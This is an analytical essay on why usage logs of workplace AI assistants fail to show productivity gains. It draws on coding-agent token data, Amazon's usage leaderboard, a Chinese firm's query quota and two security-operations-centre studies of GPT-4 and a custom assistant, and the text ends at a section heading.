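# Telling productivity gains from novelty-driven use when evaluating workplace AI tools

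## Why heavy use does not show faster or better work

A workplace AI assistant is a program, usually with a chat window, that answers questions, summarises documents and writes prose or computer code. It runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned from very large amounts of text. Employers give these assistants to people who answer customers, write software, handle government paperwork or investigate security alerts. They expect the work to become faster or better, and some months later someone has to judge whether it did.

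An employer usually has a log of who used the assistant and what they asked, because the software records this and it is easy to collect. Suppose half the staff opened the assistant in the first month and four fifths in the sixth. That is a good result for whoever ran the rollout. But if nobody timed the tasks before the assistant arrived or checked a sample of the results afterwards, the firm still does not know how long the work took or how often it was wrong. Researchers can have the same problem. Those who studied analysts at the security company eSentire had ten months of logs but no measures of performance.

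### What the log leaves out

Usage data, which companies also call adoption data or engagement data, measure how much people use a tool. Examples are the number of queries, the number of active users and the share of tickets (logged requests or problems) on which somebody used the assistant. Productivity is the work completed per unit of time at a given quality. Quality matters because a support team can always close more tickets per hour by closing them badly. The usual check on quality is an error rate, the share of decisions that an independent reviewer finds wrong.

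Heavy use of an AI tool can bring little extra output. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks as they worked with coding agents, programs that write and change code on instruction. The researchers compared the company's records of each engineer's tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI providers count and bill use, with the engineer's commits, the changes saved to the shared code. In a week when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, a heavy week (the 90th percentile of token use) consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as a light one (the 10th). Some of the extra tokens probably went into useful work that leaves no commit, because technical staff reported in a company survey that they also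 used agents for analysis, research and planning. Commits also don't measure the quality of the code or the work of reviewing it. Still, the heaviest users were largely the same people throughout, so a ranking of these engineers by tokens would mostly have reflected their habits.

Saying that a tool made work faster compares the work with its counterfactual, which is how the same work would have gone without the tool. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so evaluators compare against a baseline, a measurement of work done without the tool. The easiest baseline is the same team's work last quarter, but it is often a poor one because staff gain experience, the mix of tasks shifts and the tools themselves change. At JetBrains, a new model arrived partway through a five-week period and accounted for 45% of all token spend within two weeks.

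Comparing users with non-users has a different weakness, selection bias, which arises when the people or tasks that get the tool differ from those that do not. Suppose half of a team's tickets take 10 minutes and half take 30, and staff use the assistant only on the short ones, where it makes no difference. Assisted tickets will then average 10 minutes against 30 for the rest, and a careless reader will credit the assistant with cutting the time by two thirds. People also select themselves. In the seven weeks before the JetBrains token records began, the engineers who later showed no metered use had made a median of 65 commits, against 52 for the users, although a gap of that size could be chance. Because engineers chose how much to use the agents, Agarwal and colleagues present all their results as associations.

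The easiest alternative to timing work is to ask workers how much time AI saved them or how much it improved quality. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42% said that regular AI use saved them eight hours a week. About half of the respondents said they were not putting the saved time into other strategic projects, so even if the estimates are right, the employer may see little extra output. The estimates may also be wrong. In a randomised trial, software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had actually slowed them down.

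A randomised trial avoids selection bias by using a lottery to decide who gets the tool, so that the two groups are alike on average in skill, workload and enthusiasm. If their speed or error rate then differs by more than chance would produce, the tool is the likely cause.

Difference-in-differences estimates a tool's effect when access to the tool was not randomly assigned. It compares the change over time in a group that got the tool with the change over the same period in a group that did not. If one team's time per ticket falls from 20 minutes to 17 with the tool, and another team's falls from 20 to 18 without it, the estimated effect is a saving of one minute per ticket. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

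Even when a lottery decides who gets access to an AI tool, it doesn't determine how much they use it. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, agents with access used an AI suggestion in 21.5% of chats, and the rate varied widely between agents. The researchers therefore estimated both the average effect of having access, across everyone who received the tool, and the effect of using it. These can differ greatly. If access shortened the average chat by one minute and agents used the tool in a fifth of chats, the saving in those chats would be five minutes, provided that access changed nothing in the others. This calculation requires measured chat times as well as usage data.

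### Novelty, convenience and avoidance

People also use or avoid a tool for reasons that have little to do with how well it works, and some of these reasons raise usage figures while others lower them.

The novelty effect is a rise in use, enthusiasm or output that happens because a tool is new and fades as it becomes familiar. Early usage data therefore overstate lasting use, and the later, more accurate figure looks like a decline. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Microsoft's office programs, found that use peaked at 55% when workers first got access and then fell modestly. But the researchers note that workers' limited knowledge of what the tool could do may have held down use in those early months.

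A fall in use can be a good sign. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports on an eight-week Copilot pilot at a state transportation department in the United States. Staff rated the assistant significantly less useful after working with it than before, but their trust and their intention to keep using it barely changed. The researchers warn public agencies against reading reduced use for some tasks as lost interest, since it may reflect a more realistic idea of where the tool fits. By contrast, in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), scientific and administrative staff saw more benefit in Copilot as they gained experience with it. Both studies' results are self-reported and do not measure the tool's effect on the work.

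Convenience use happens when people use a tool because it is close to hand or pleasant, whether or not it speeds up or improves their work. For example, someone might ask the assistant to polish an email that was already fine, or to find a fact that an ordinary search would have found as quickly. Convenience raises usage figures, as novelty does, but there is no reason to expect it to fade, so waiting six months for the excitement to pass will not remove it. Convenience may be worth paying for if it makes the day less tiring, but an employer who wants to claim that benefit should ask about it separately and not count it as productivity.

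Avoidance, by contrast, means staying away from the tool for reasons other than its measured usefulness, such as fear of errors, so usage data understates what the tool could do. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, name as reasons attachment to established routines, the effort of learning and workers' fear of losing their jobs if they show what AI can do. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) also cautions that workers may not use AI on every task where they would gain from it. An employee who is afraid of the assistant and one who tested it carefully and found it no help look the same in the usage log, but only the first is a case of avoidance and a reason for training.

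Novelty and convenience raise use, while avoidance lowers it, so evaluators can't estimate a tool's value by applying a standard correction to its usage figures. They need other measurements to find out how much each factor affects use.

### One hundred tickets

Staff can use an assistant heavily without saving any time overall. Suppose a team handles 100 tickets that each take 20 minutes without help, or 2,000 minutes in total. The assistant saves 5 minutes on each of 30 tickets. Staff also open it out of curiosity or convenience on another 50, where reading and checking its answer adds 3 minutes each. The time saved equals the time added, so the batch still takes 2,000 minutes, even though staff used the assistant on 80 tickets. Some months later, curiosity has faded and those 50 tickets have fallen to 10, while the 30 useful cases are unchanged. Staff now use the assistant on 40 tickets,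 and the batch takes 1,880 minutes.

| | At first | After curiosity fades |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets where the assistant saves 5 minutes | 30 | 30 |
| Tickets where it costs 3 minutes | 50 | 10 |
| Tickets without it | 20 | 60 |
| Share of tickets assisted | 80% | 40% |
| Minutes gained | 150 | 150 |
| Minutes lost | 150 | 30 |
| Net saving | 0 | 120 (6%) |

At first the gains and losses cancel, and the team finishes no sooner than it would have without the assistant. Later it finishes 120 minutes sooner, a saving of 6%. A manager with only the usage data would have judged the first period a success, when the team used the assistant on four tickets in five, and worried about the second, when use had halved.

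A fall in use can also reduce the time a team saves. Suppose that after curiosity has faded, a rumour about the assistant's mistakes leads staff to stop using it on 12 of the 30 tickets where it helps. Use falls again, from 40% to 28%. The gain drops to 90 minutes while the loss stays at 30, so the net saving halves from 120 minutes to 60.

The table also treats assisted and unassisted answers as equally good. Two extra mistakes that each took an hour to repair would cancel the 120 minutes, and neither the usage log nor the timings of the original tickets would show those mistakes.

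### When use earns a reward

So far the staff have had no reason to care what the usage log shows. Once use brings praise or protects a job, some of them will use the tool just to raise their logged use.

In 2026, Amazon's internal leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, its AI-assisted coding platform, and awarded badges for it. In May, Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relayed a Financial Times report that staff were running the tool on trivial tasks to climb the board, a practice nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". For *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*, a 404 Media reporter spoke directly to employees who admitted to cheating, one of whom had started after management complained of too little AI use. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that the complaint came in a performance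 review and that workers could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs.

An Amazon spokesperson said that employees built the board as a beta project without formal approval, and that the company does not treat usage as a performance metric. Amazon shut it down on 29 May, as the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* reported, and told employees that it had served its purpose of raising awareness. The board's official status hardly affects the value of the usage log. Staff told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching the numbers anyway, and that belief is enough to change what people type.

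Press reports show that some employees inflated their use, but not how many. Gong and colleagues could establish this for one firm because they had the text and time of every query. The firm, a large medical-device company in China, opened an internal assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. Management then required everyone to submit 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine for repeated ones. Use surged, with a rush towards the end of each month. Of the employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. The researchers classed 31% of the queries as repeated, personal or off-task.

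In July the company halved the target to 100. Headquarters announced the change in an informal memo. Nineteen branches switched at once, but others waited, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. This staggered rollout let the researchers use the branches that switched later as a comparison for those that switched earlier. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that the lower target cut queries by 29 per employee per month, or 30%, and that repeated or off-task queries made up about nine tenths of the drop. Monthly sales rose by 7% among sales staff, the only employees with individual performance records.

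This real company showed the same pattern as the 100 tickets, with much less use and more output. The branches were not randomly assigned to switch, but sales in switching and waiting branches had moved in parallel beforehand, which supports the comparison. I would trust the direction of the result more than the explanation for it. At two minutes each, 29 queries take about an hour a month, which seems too little to account for 7% more sales, so the relief of a lighter quota may have helped in other ways. The 7% also measures the effect of relaxing a target, not the value of the assistant itself.

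Token counts can mislead even when nobody is inflating them, because longer sessions do not reliably produce better work. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) compares AI agents told to use as many tokens as possible with agents told to get a correct result at the lowest cost. For the token-maximising agents, success on a standard set of software repair tasks rose at first as interactions grew longer, then levelled off or fell. Sessions by human developers followed a similar curve, though this may be because the longest sessions involved the hardest problems.

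On 27 October 2026 Amazon published new guidance for its engineers, which Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* summarized as saying that usage is not the goal. The memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), takes a more mixed position. Terkowitz, a vice president and engineer at the company, wants to measure long-term outcomes and calls token use and adoption "deeply flawed" substitutes for them. The memo says engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should document why and tell a manager, because that is "a finding, not a failing". This is an excellent rule for evaluation because it lets people record whether they considered a tool and rejected it or avoided it.

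Yet Terkowitz also writes that the flawed metrics correlate well with the outputs that matter. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, adds that Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. The memo attributes the correlation to rising productivity on the teams that have embraced AI most, and to slow adopters falling behind. That may be true, but the same correlation would appear if the strongest teams were also the quickest to take up new tools. The advice to managers, which Osmonbekov (2026) also picks out in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, is more useful. It is to look at the lightest tenth of users to learn why they hold back, and at the heaviest tenth to see whether their output has grown to match their use. Usage data can show managers where to look in this way.

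A firm may reasonably reward or require use to get people past their initial reluctance. Gil Luria, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, was uneasy about the leaderboards but observed that most people will not try something new without an incentive. Consistent with this, another 31.2% of employees at the medical-device company used the assistant for the first time in the first month of its mandate. But while the pressure lasts, a firm should expect its usage data to be nearly worthless as evidence of benefit.

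### What voluntary use can show

The best argument for taking usage data seriously applies to staff who are under no pressure to use a tool. Workers with deadlines tend to drop tools that waste their time, so if they still open an assistant a year after it arrived, with no quota or leaderboard, they probably get something from it. I think this argument is right within limits, and the 100 tickets illustrate why. At first the assistant helped on 30 of the 80 tickets where staff used it, or 38%. After use fell to 40 tickets, it still helped on 30, or 75%. Staff had stopped much of the worthless use, so each remaining use was better evidence of value. Something similar happened when the medical-device company relaxed its target, since the padding fell away while non-repeated, work-related queries hardly changed.

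The filter is weakest where it depends on people noticing the waste. A tool that turns a 20-minute ticket into a 23-minute one will not feel slow, particularly if the extra minutes go into reading fluent prose and the tiring part of the job has shrunk. The filter also fails when the extra work falls on somebody else. Osmonbekov reports that Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, has complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. The sender saves time and so has good reason to keep using the tool. A log of the sender's use would show steady, voluntary and growing adoption while the team as a whole slowed down.

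Persistent use also doesn't show how large the benefit is. If staff use an assistant on 40 tickets in 100 and it saves 5 minutes on each, the team gains 200 minutes, or 10% of its time on those 100 tickets. If it saves 30 seconds on each, the team gains 20 minutes, or 1%. People might well keep using it in both cases, and the usage data would be identical, but a licence fee that is well worth paying for a 10% gain could exceed the value of a 1% gain.

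## A security team's ten months of logs with no performance measures

The security analysts at eSentire were free to use their AI assistant or ignore it, so their logs should contain little use meant only to meet a quota or climb a leaderboard. The logs cover ten months, which gave early excitement some time to fade. They should therefore be a favorable test of whether voluntary use alone can show that an assistant makes people better at their jobs.

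eSentire is a Canadian company that watches other organisations' computers for attacks, day and night, from centres in Canada and Ireland. A team that does this work is a security operations centre. When monitoring software raises an alert, an analyst judges whether it matters, looks for related signals, gathers background and then either closes the alert or escalates it. The time from taking up an alert to making that decision is the triage time. The evidence is often hard to read. An alert may contain a long command that some program ran on a customer's machine, and the analyst has to work out what the command did before deciding anything.

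### What the researchers collected

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 between 18 May 2023 and 7 March 2024. Most of the researchers worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and one worked at eSentire. The analysts volunteered and agreed to the logging. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, through a browser chat page with no connection to the internet or to the company's security systems, so they had to paste in any command they wanted explained. The company told them not to share sensitive or identifying data.

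Because the log held the text of each query, the researchers could study what analysts asked as well as how often. Three of them labelled every query by phrasing (such as "what does [x] do"), subject (such as a command or a file) and task (such as understanding a command or correcting grammar). They practised on 20 queries together, then each labelled the same 310 alone. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.90 for phrasing, 0.82 for subject and 0.79 for task, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement. The three then divided up the rest, about 900 queries each, and checked one another's work. They also grouped successive queries on the same topic into 532 conversations.

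The coding is careful, so a reader can trust the account of what analysts asked about. The researchers did not code GPT-4's answers in the same way. They read them only to understand what the analyst wanted, partly because they saw no objective standard for a useful answer. They also dropped 32 queries to which GPT-4 gave no meaningful response. That does no harm in a study of what people ask, but those queries would count as failures in an evaluation of the tool. The dataset included the answers, so an experienced analyst could have marked a sample of the explanations right or wrong and produced at least a rough error rate.

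The largest group of queries, 950 (31%), asked GPT-4 to interpret, analyse or write commands. Another 690 (22%) asked it to write or edit text, and 339 (11%) concerned code, scripts and regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. No other task exceeded about 5%. The order of the top tasks did not change when the researchers left out the ten most active analysts, so the mix does not merely reflect a few people's habits.

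A companion paper on the same deployment used software to sort the queries into topics and had similar findings. Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, found that about 40% of use was for making sense of complex strings of text. In one of their two analyses, GPT-4 itself sorted the queries and assigned 29% of them to command-line work.

### Eleven heavy users and thirty-four light ones

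Analysts sent fewer than 10 queries a day from May to August 2023 and more than 30 a day in January and February 2024. Four analysts used the assistant in May, 18 in July and 25 in February, the busiest month. The log ended in the first week of March, by which time 16 had already used it that month.

Singh and colleagues sorted the analysts into three groups by total queries. Thirty-four light users sent 559 queries, ten moderate users sent 1,902, and one person sent 629. The moderate users and the one heaviest user, eleven people in all, sent 82% of the queries, while the other 34 averaged about 16 each over the ten months. The researchers concluded that use had moved from occasional exploration to routine integration, with the strongest growth among the eleven.

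Part of that conclusion follows from how they formed the groups. They sorted people by total use, so anyone whose use grew strongly would end up among the heavy users, while anyone who started in January had little time to build up a total. Finding that heavy users drove the tool's growth is therefore close to circular. A fairer test would sort analysts by something fixed in advance, such as job grade or the month they first got access.

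The researchers had no measure of triage speed, false positives (harmless activity treated as a threat), or the accuracy of GPT-4's answers or of the investigations. They set out to learn how analysts used the model. They take the high engagement as a sign that analysts found it useful, but say they cannot conclude that decisions became better or faster. They add that some people may have used GPT-4 because it was new or conveniently accessible. Privacy rules kept them from speaking to the analysts, so they could not ask about this. Such measures can be collected in security work, since Microsoft has compared resolution times for its own security assistant against control groups.

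### How a total can rise while everyone's use falls

A rising query total is weak evidence against a novelty effect when new people keep joining. Suppose five analysts start using an assistant each month, and each sends 40 queries in their first month, 20 in their second and 10 a month after that. The total rises every month even though each analyst's use falls by three quarters within two months, which is a severe novelty effect.

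| Month | People using it | Queries from new users | Queries from returning users | Total | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 200 | 150 | 350 | 23 |
| 4 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 | 250 | 450 | 18 |

Each new group brings 200 queries, which more than offsets the decline in queries from earlier groups. By the fifth month, returning users also send most of the queries. Singh and colleagues report the same thing at eSentire in early 2024 and take it as a sign that the tool was becoming part of daily work. In this example, it shows only that people who joined earlier outnumber the newcomers four to one.

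Monthly queries grow until the firm runs out of new users. With 45 analysts joining at five a month, the total peaks at 650 queries in the ninth month, then drops to 500 in the tenth and 450 in the eleventh. An evaluator who stopped counting after nine months would see only growth.

To find out whether something like this happened at eSentire, a reader would need each month's queries split by the month in which the analysts had started, which the study's appendix does not include. One appendix chart shows active analysts per month and another divides them into new and returning, so a reader can see roughly how many people started when. But the returning group combines everyone who started in any earlier month, and both charts count people, so an analyst who sent one query in February counts the same as one who sent a hundred. According to the accompanying text, the proportions of new and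 returning analysts both rose each month, which is impossible for two shares of one total. Another appendix chart shows monthly queries by task, but again for all analysts together.

The published figures do allow a cruder check, which goes against the simplest novelty explanation. If everyone started keen and then lost interest at the same rate, the average per person would fall, as it does in the example, from 40 queries to 18 as the number of users grows to 25. At eSentire, use per active analyst roughly doubled. In July 2023, 18 analysts together sent fewer than 10 queries a day, or at most about 17 each for the month. In February 2024, 25 analysts sent more than 30 a day, or at least about 35 each.

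But an average can double because a few people do far more, and the eleven heavy users could have produced the whole rise while most of the others drifted away. Easier access is another possible cause. Lochner and Keplinger write that the company enabled its chat application in September 2023, four months after the log used by Singh and colleagues begins and just before use rose sharply. The two papers give different dates and totals. The companion paper reports 3,787 interactions between October 2023 and February 2024, but calls this ten months. At its stated average of 14 a day, that many interactions would take about 270 days, so the ten months are probably right and the October start is a mistake. If a new or better application did arrive in September, some of the later growth came from that.

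The researchers could settle much of this with data they already have. The logs include an analyst's identifier and a date for each query, so they could plot each analyst's use by months since that analyst's first query. This would approximate time since access, meaning how long each person has had the tool. A curve that falls and then levels off would show how much of the early use was novelty.

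### Three explanations for the same queries

Even a perfect record of each analyst's use over time would not show how valuable that use was. GPT-4 may have made analysts faster or more accurate. They may have used it out of curiosity or convenience, with little effect on their work. Sceptics may also have held back from uses that would have helped. All three could be true at the same time for different analysts.

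The returning users are the best evidence for a real gain. The heaviest user relied on GPT-4 month after month, and most active analysts typically came back to it within an hour or two, as if consulting it between steps of an investigation. Curiosity fades, so it is a poor explanation for this pattern, but convenience could explain it. Lochner and Keplinger give the example of an operator who pasted in a command that checks the settings of the Windows firewall. They think the operator could probably have understood it unaided, and they say that GPT-4 saved time, but they did not measure how long anything took. GPT-4's answers in this deployment averaged 161 words, which take about 40 seconds to read, and the analyst also has to switch to the browser, paste the command and wait. The log entries would be identical for an analyst who saved about four minutes by avoiding five minutes in the documentation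 and one who lost time because they could have read the command in 20 seconds.

About 41% of the queries (1,277) stood alone, and 57% of the conversations with more than one query ended after two. Singh and colleagues take short exchanges as a sign of focused, goal-directed work, which is plausible because someone who needs one command explained needs only one answer. But an analyst who was briefly trying out the assistant would also leave a single query, as would one who got a poor answer and went back to a search engine. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the analyst did next, for example whether they used the explanation in the incident notes, and the logs cover only the chats.

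The analysts were mostly not playing, which rules out one version of the curiosity explanation. The researchers compared the queries with the NICE Framework, an American catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills in cybersecurity work, and matched 93% of them to at least one entry. But relevance to the job is a weak test. The catalogue includes effective communication, so convenience use such as needless polishing of an email also counts as a match.

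Some independent evidence suggests that help with text editing brings real gains. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant that researchers built while working as analysts in a security centre, summarises an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while analysts who wrote them with a model could spend less effort and produce clearer, more consistent text. Some of eSentire's 690 text queries may have brought the same benefit, but only 31 were labelled as improving an incident description. General rewriting and grammar correction were more common labels.

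Some of the use had little to do with the work. Several of the longer conversations probably concerned CVs or performance reviews. Another 73 queries dealt with training and interview questions, and a handful were requests for jokes or questions about world events. The log also counts 75 thank-you messages as queries. Help with a CV may be valuable to an analyst, but it doesn't benefit the employer, who may lose the analyst as a result. These uses are too few to explain the threefold rise in queries, since removing every query that matched nothing in the NICE catalogue would cut the total by only about 7%.

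The most widely reported finding is that only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether a command was malicious. Among the 950 command queries the share was 3%, and those requests came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer evidence and context and want to make the decision themselves. Skilled people who use a tool this way may well be gaining from it. But the low share could also mean that analysts avoided asking for verdicts because they feared a hallucination, a fluent but false answer, on the one question where a mistake could let an attacker through.

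Interviews elsewhere make that fear credible. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners across the full range of roles in security centres. Most valued language models for repetitive, low-level work such as reporting, and a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. The interviewees were describing other workplaces, so their answers do not show why eSentire's analysts rarely asked GPT-4 for verdicts. The analysts may also have held back because GPT-4 often lacked the context for a sound verdict. It had no access to the company's systems, and they could not give it identifying details. If so, not asking was sensible, and better access would change the analysts' behaviour but reassurance would not.

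The 4% also doesn't rule out that GPT-4's judgement influenced decisions. When analysts asked only what a command did, the answers often also pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risk and recommended next steps. An analyst could therefore act on GPT-4's view of whether something was malicious without having asked for it. Whether this made decisions better or worse depends on how often GPT-4 was right, which nobody checked.

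The log is weakest on avoidance because it covers only people who sent at least one query, which leaves out the firmest sceptics. Lochner and Keplinger ask why some operators use the tool while others do not, so some analysts evidently never used it. Neither paper reports how many there were or compares their work with that of the users.

### The analysts who stopped

Singh and colleagues examined 13 light users who were active for only one or two months. Nine showed no sign of frustration, which suggests that they tried the assistant, or used it for a particular job, and moved on. Three may have left because something went wrong. One got two wrong answers in a row, one stopped as soon as GPT-4 refused a request, and one kept asking which version of the model was answering. The other user stopped after several command queries for no apparent reason.

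Curiosity is a natural explanation for the nine, though an analyst who considered the tool carefully and found it no help would look the same in the log. The person who left after two wrong answers is harder to place. Two answers are a very small sample, which suggests avoidance, but this analyst had at least tested GPT-4 and seen it misclassify something. The log doesn't show whether the people who stayed had tested it. Six other analysts had mixed experiences and remained active for four to eight months, including two who met apparent errors and carried on. The researchers think that the assistant's perceived usefulness outweighed its mistakes for them. That may be so, but they may also have missed some of the mistakes, which would be a worse outcome than leaving.

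Some of the 13 may not have stopped. The log ends on 7 March 2024, so anyone who started in February could show at most two months of activity, even if they were still using the assistant. The researchers do not say when the 13 began. In the example above, where five people join each month for nine months, ten of the 45 would look like early leavers only because they started in the last two months. Fewer people probably started that late at eSentire, where at least 13 had begun by June, but any who did should be counted separately from those who stopped.

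The monthly counts suggest that a larger group lapsed. According to Singh and colleagues, all 45 analysts had tried the assistant by early 2024, but only 25 used it in February, the busiest month. So about 20 people who had tried it, or 44%, did not use it that month, though some may have been on leave or in a new job. A report that opened with this figure would give a very different impression from one that opened with the tripling of daily queries, although both come from the same log.

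### From a usage log to a productivity claim

Some accounts of the study are less cautious than the paper. In a news release, CSIRO (2025) quoted Mohan Baruwal Chhetri, one of the researchers, as saying that the collaborative approach "frees up time for higher-value tasks". SC Magazine UK, a trade publication, reported that the findings pointed to less fatigue and more time for higher-value work. The researchers had measured neither time nor fatigue. eSentire wrote on its website that it had carried out the study to "truly measure the impact" of language models on its analysts, which the paper says it could not do. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, is more careful, noting that the evidence comes from a single organisation and awaits replication.

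The company has since moved to Atlas AI, a system of several cooperating AI agents. It says the system completes a full preliminary investigation in under 7 minutes, down from more than 5 hours. But the same page gives no figure for how long analysts then spend checking the result, or for how often the result is wrong. An analyst who has to redo part of an investigation saves less time than the company's figures suggest.

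The 2023 version of GPT-4 has long been superseded, so even a perfect measurement of its effect on these 45 people would be a poor guide to what a security team would gain from an assistant today. The study is still useful because a firm that installs a far better model will face the same measurement problem.

In August 2025 CSIRO announced a next phase that would use two years of data to follow how analysts' use of GPT-4 evolves, and would compare the logs with the analysts' own accounts. By early December 2026 no results appeared to be public, and *It is Not Yet Another Tool* and *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, which both review earlier work in this area, cite only the original study. The longer log should help distinguish novelty-driven use from lasting use, since it would show what people do in their second year, and the analysts could explain why some of them stopped. But usage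 logs and self-reports will not show whether the work became faster or better unless the researchers also obtain triage times and an independent check of decisions.

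## A university security team that timed its tickets without a measured baseline

Researchers at the University of South Florida built an AI assistant and tried it in a university security operations centre. They collected data on how long alerts took to investigate and what analysts finally wrote about them, neither of which is in the eSentire logs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives closing times for 108 real tickets and concludes that the assistant saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time. The researchers measured the times with the assistant but relied on the analysts' memories for the times without it.

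Most of the analysts are paid part-time student workers who take the first look at each alert. Two doctoral students joined them in June 2025 and, according to Guzzo in *From classroom to command center*, worked 20 hours a week as equals of the other interns. The fieldwork lasted 14 months. In a typical ticket, a computer on the campus network has contacted a suspicious address. The analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the network logs for the machine involved, finds out who owns it and writes a closing report. The fieldworkers noticed that analysts spent little time deciding whether the alert mattered and much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

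They therefore built an assistant to do the copying. It runs on a language model hosted inside the organisation's network, queries the same systems an analyst would, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't change anything in those systems, and the analyst still makes the decision and closes the ticket. From 29 April 2026 the researchers offered it for voluntary use to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the centre. By 31 July six analysts had used it on 108 tickets, and three of them (A2, A3 and A5) accounted for 100 of those.

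### From three tickets to half the queue

Analysts used the assistant on 1.4% of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four weeks of the record, with a peak of 65.4% in week 15.

The researchers trace the largest shift to 28 May, when they changed how the assistant presented its evidence. Until then it had reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The new version also captured a screenshot of each page it consulted, such as the reputation service's entry for an address. The language model could invent a result in its text, but it cannot produce the screenshots. Analysts used the assistant on three tickets before the change and 105 afterwards. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later reports.

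The analysts who ignored the early version during the first four weeks may have judged it correctly, because an analyst who has to repeat every lookup saves very little time. Later use may reflect easier checking rather than growing trust, since the investigation behind the draft stayed the same while the work of checking it shrank. Timed tickets from before and after 28 May could have shown how much that work shrank, but three early tickets are too few.

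*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at a multinational company. Analysts there disliked a tool for writing database searches because it filled in generic or invented values. They used it more once they could paste in their own logs and it had examples from their work. The paper also relies on the analysts' reports for the time saved.

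Use started near zero and climbed for months, which does not look like a simple novelty effect. But the South Florida researchers kept giving people new reasons to try the assistant. They released a new report layout on 17 July, after which use climbed again, and they were available throughout to answer questions. The record ends in its busiest week, so we can't tell whether use held up once the improvements stopped. The researchers attribute the ups and downs in the weekly share to the main users' shifts. The heaviest use, in week 15, came in August, after the last of the 108 tickets.

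### Three analysts and their times

For each of the 108 tickets, the clock started when the analyst loaded the ticket into the assistant and stopped when the analyst closed the ticket. It kept running through other alerts, handovers and the end of a shift. Times ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days, so the researchers report medians, which a few very long tickets barely affect.

The researchers had no measured times for tickets handled by hand, because no system records when an analyst starts on a ticket. Instead, before the launch, they asked each analyst how long a ticket usually took. After the analysts had used the assistant, the researchers asked them how much time it saved.

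| Analyst | Tickets | Median with the assistant | Middle half of times | Remembered time by hand | Saving reported later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 min | 7.5–23.3 min | 10–20 min | about half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 min | 6.0–13.4 min | about 15 min, up to an hour if novel | about 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 min | 16.3–40.8 min | 8 min if routine, 20–30 min if complex | 10 min per ticket |

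A3 has the clearest case. The median of 7.6 minutes is 49% below the remembered 15 minutes, a slightly larger saving than A3 claimed.

A2's figures are consistent with a saving of anywhere from six seconds to half the time per ticket, depending on whether 9.9 minutes is compared with the bottom or the top of the range A2 remembered. A2 reported a saving of half. The researchers could have narrowed the estimate by asking about particular types of alert, since A2 said the time depended on how familiar the ticket was.

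A5's figures don't support the claimed saving for routine tickets. The median of 20.6 minutes is more than two and a half times the 8 minutes A5 remembered spending on a routine ticket by hand. The median is consistent with a saving only if most of the 19 tickets were complex, and the saving would then be between zero and 31%. The later estimate of 10 minutes saved per ticket can't apply to tickets that took only 8 minutes by hand. The researchers call A5's timing ambiguous but still credit A5 with a saving of at least 30%, based on that estimate.

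Interruptions may explain part of A5's result. The clock measures elapsed time, so it overstates the effort a ticket took and, to that extent, makes the comparison unfair to the assistant. But even A5's faster tickets were slow, with three quarters of all A5's tickets taking more than 16.3 minutes. If A5's tickets were mostly routine, interruptions would have had to double the time on nearly all of them. That could happen if A5 habitually started the assistant and did something else while it worked. The researchers logged the timing of each run, so they could have separated the wait for a draft from the time the analyst spent on it afterwards.

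The 30 to 50% range therefore depends heavily on the follow-up interviews. The analysts gave their answers to colleagues who had built the tool, and the centre's manager and assistant manager co-wrote the paper. The managers could not see the assistant's logs, but analysts may still have found it awkward to give a lukewarm answer.

### How far to trust a remembered baseline

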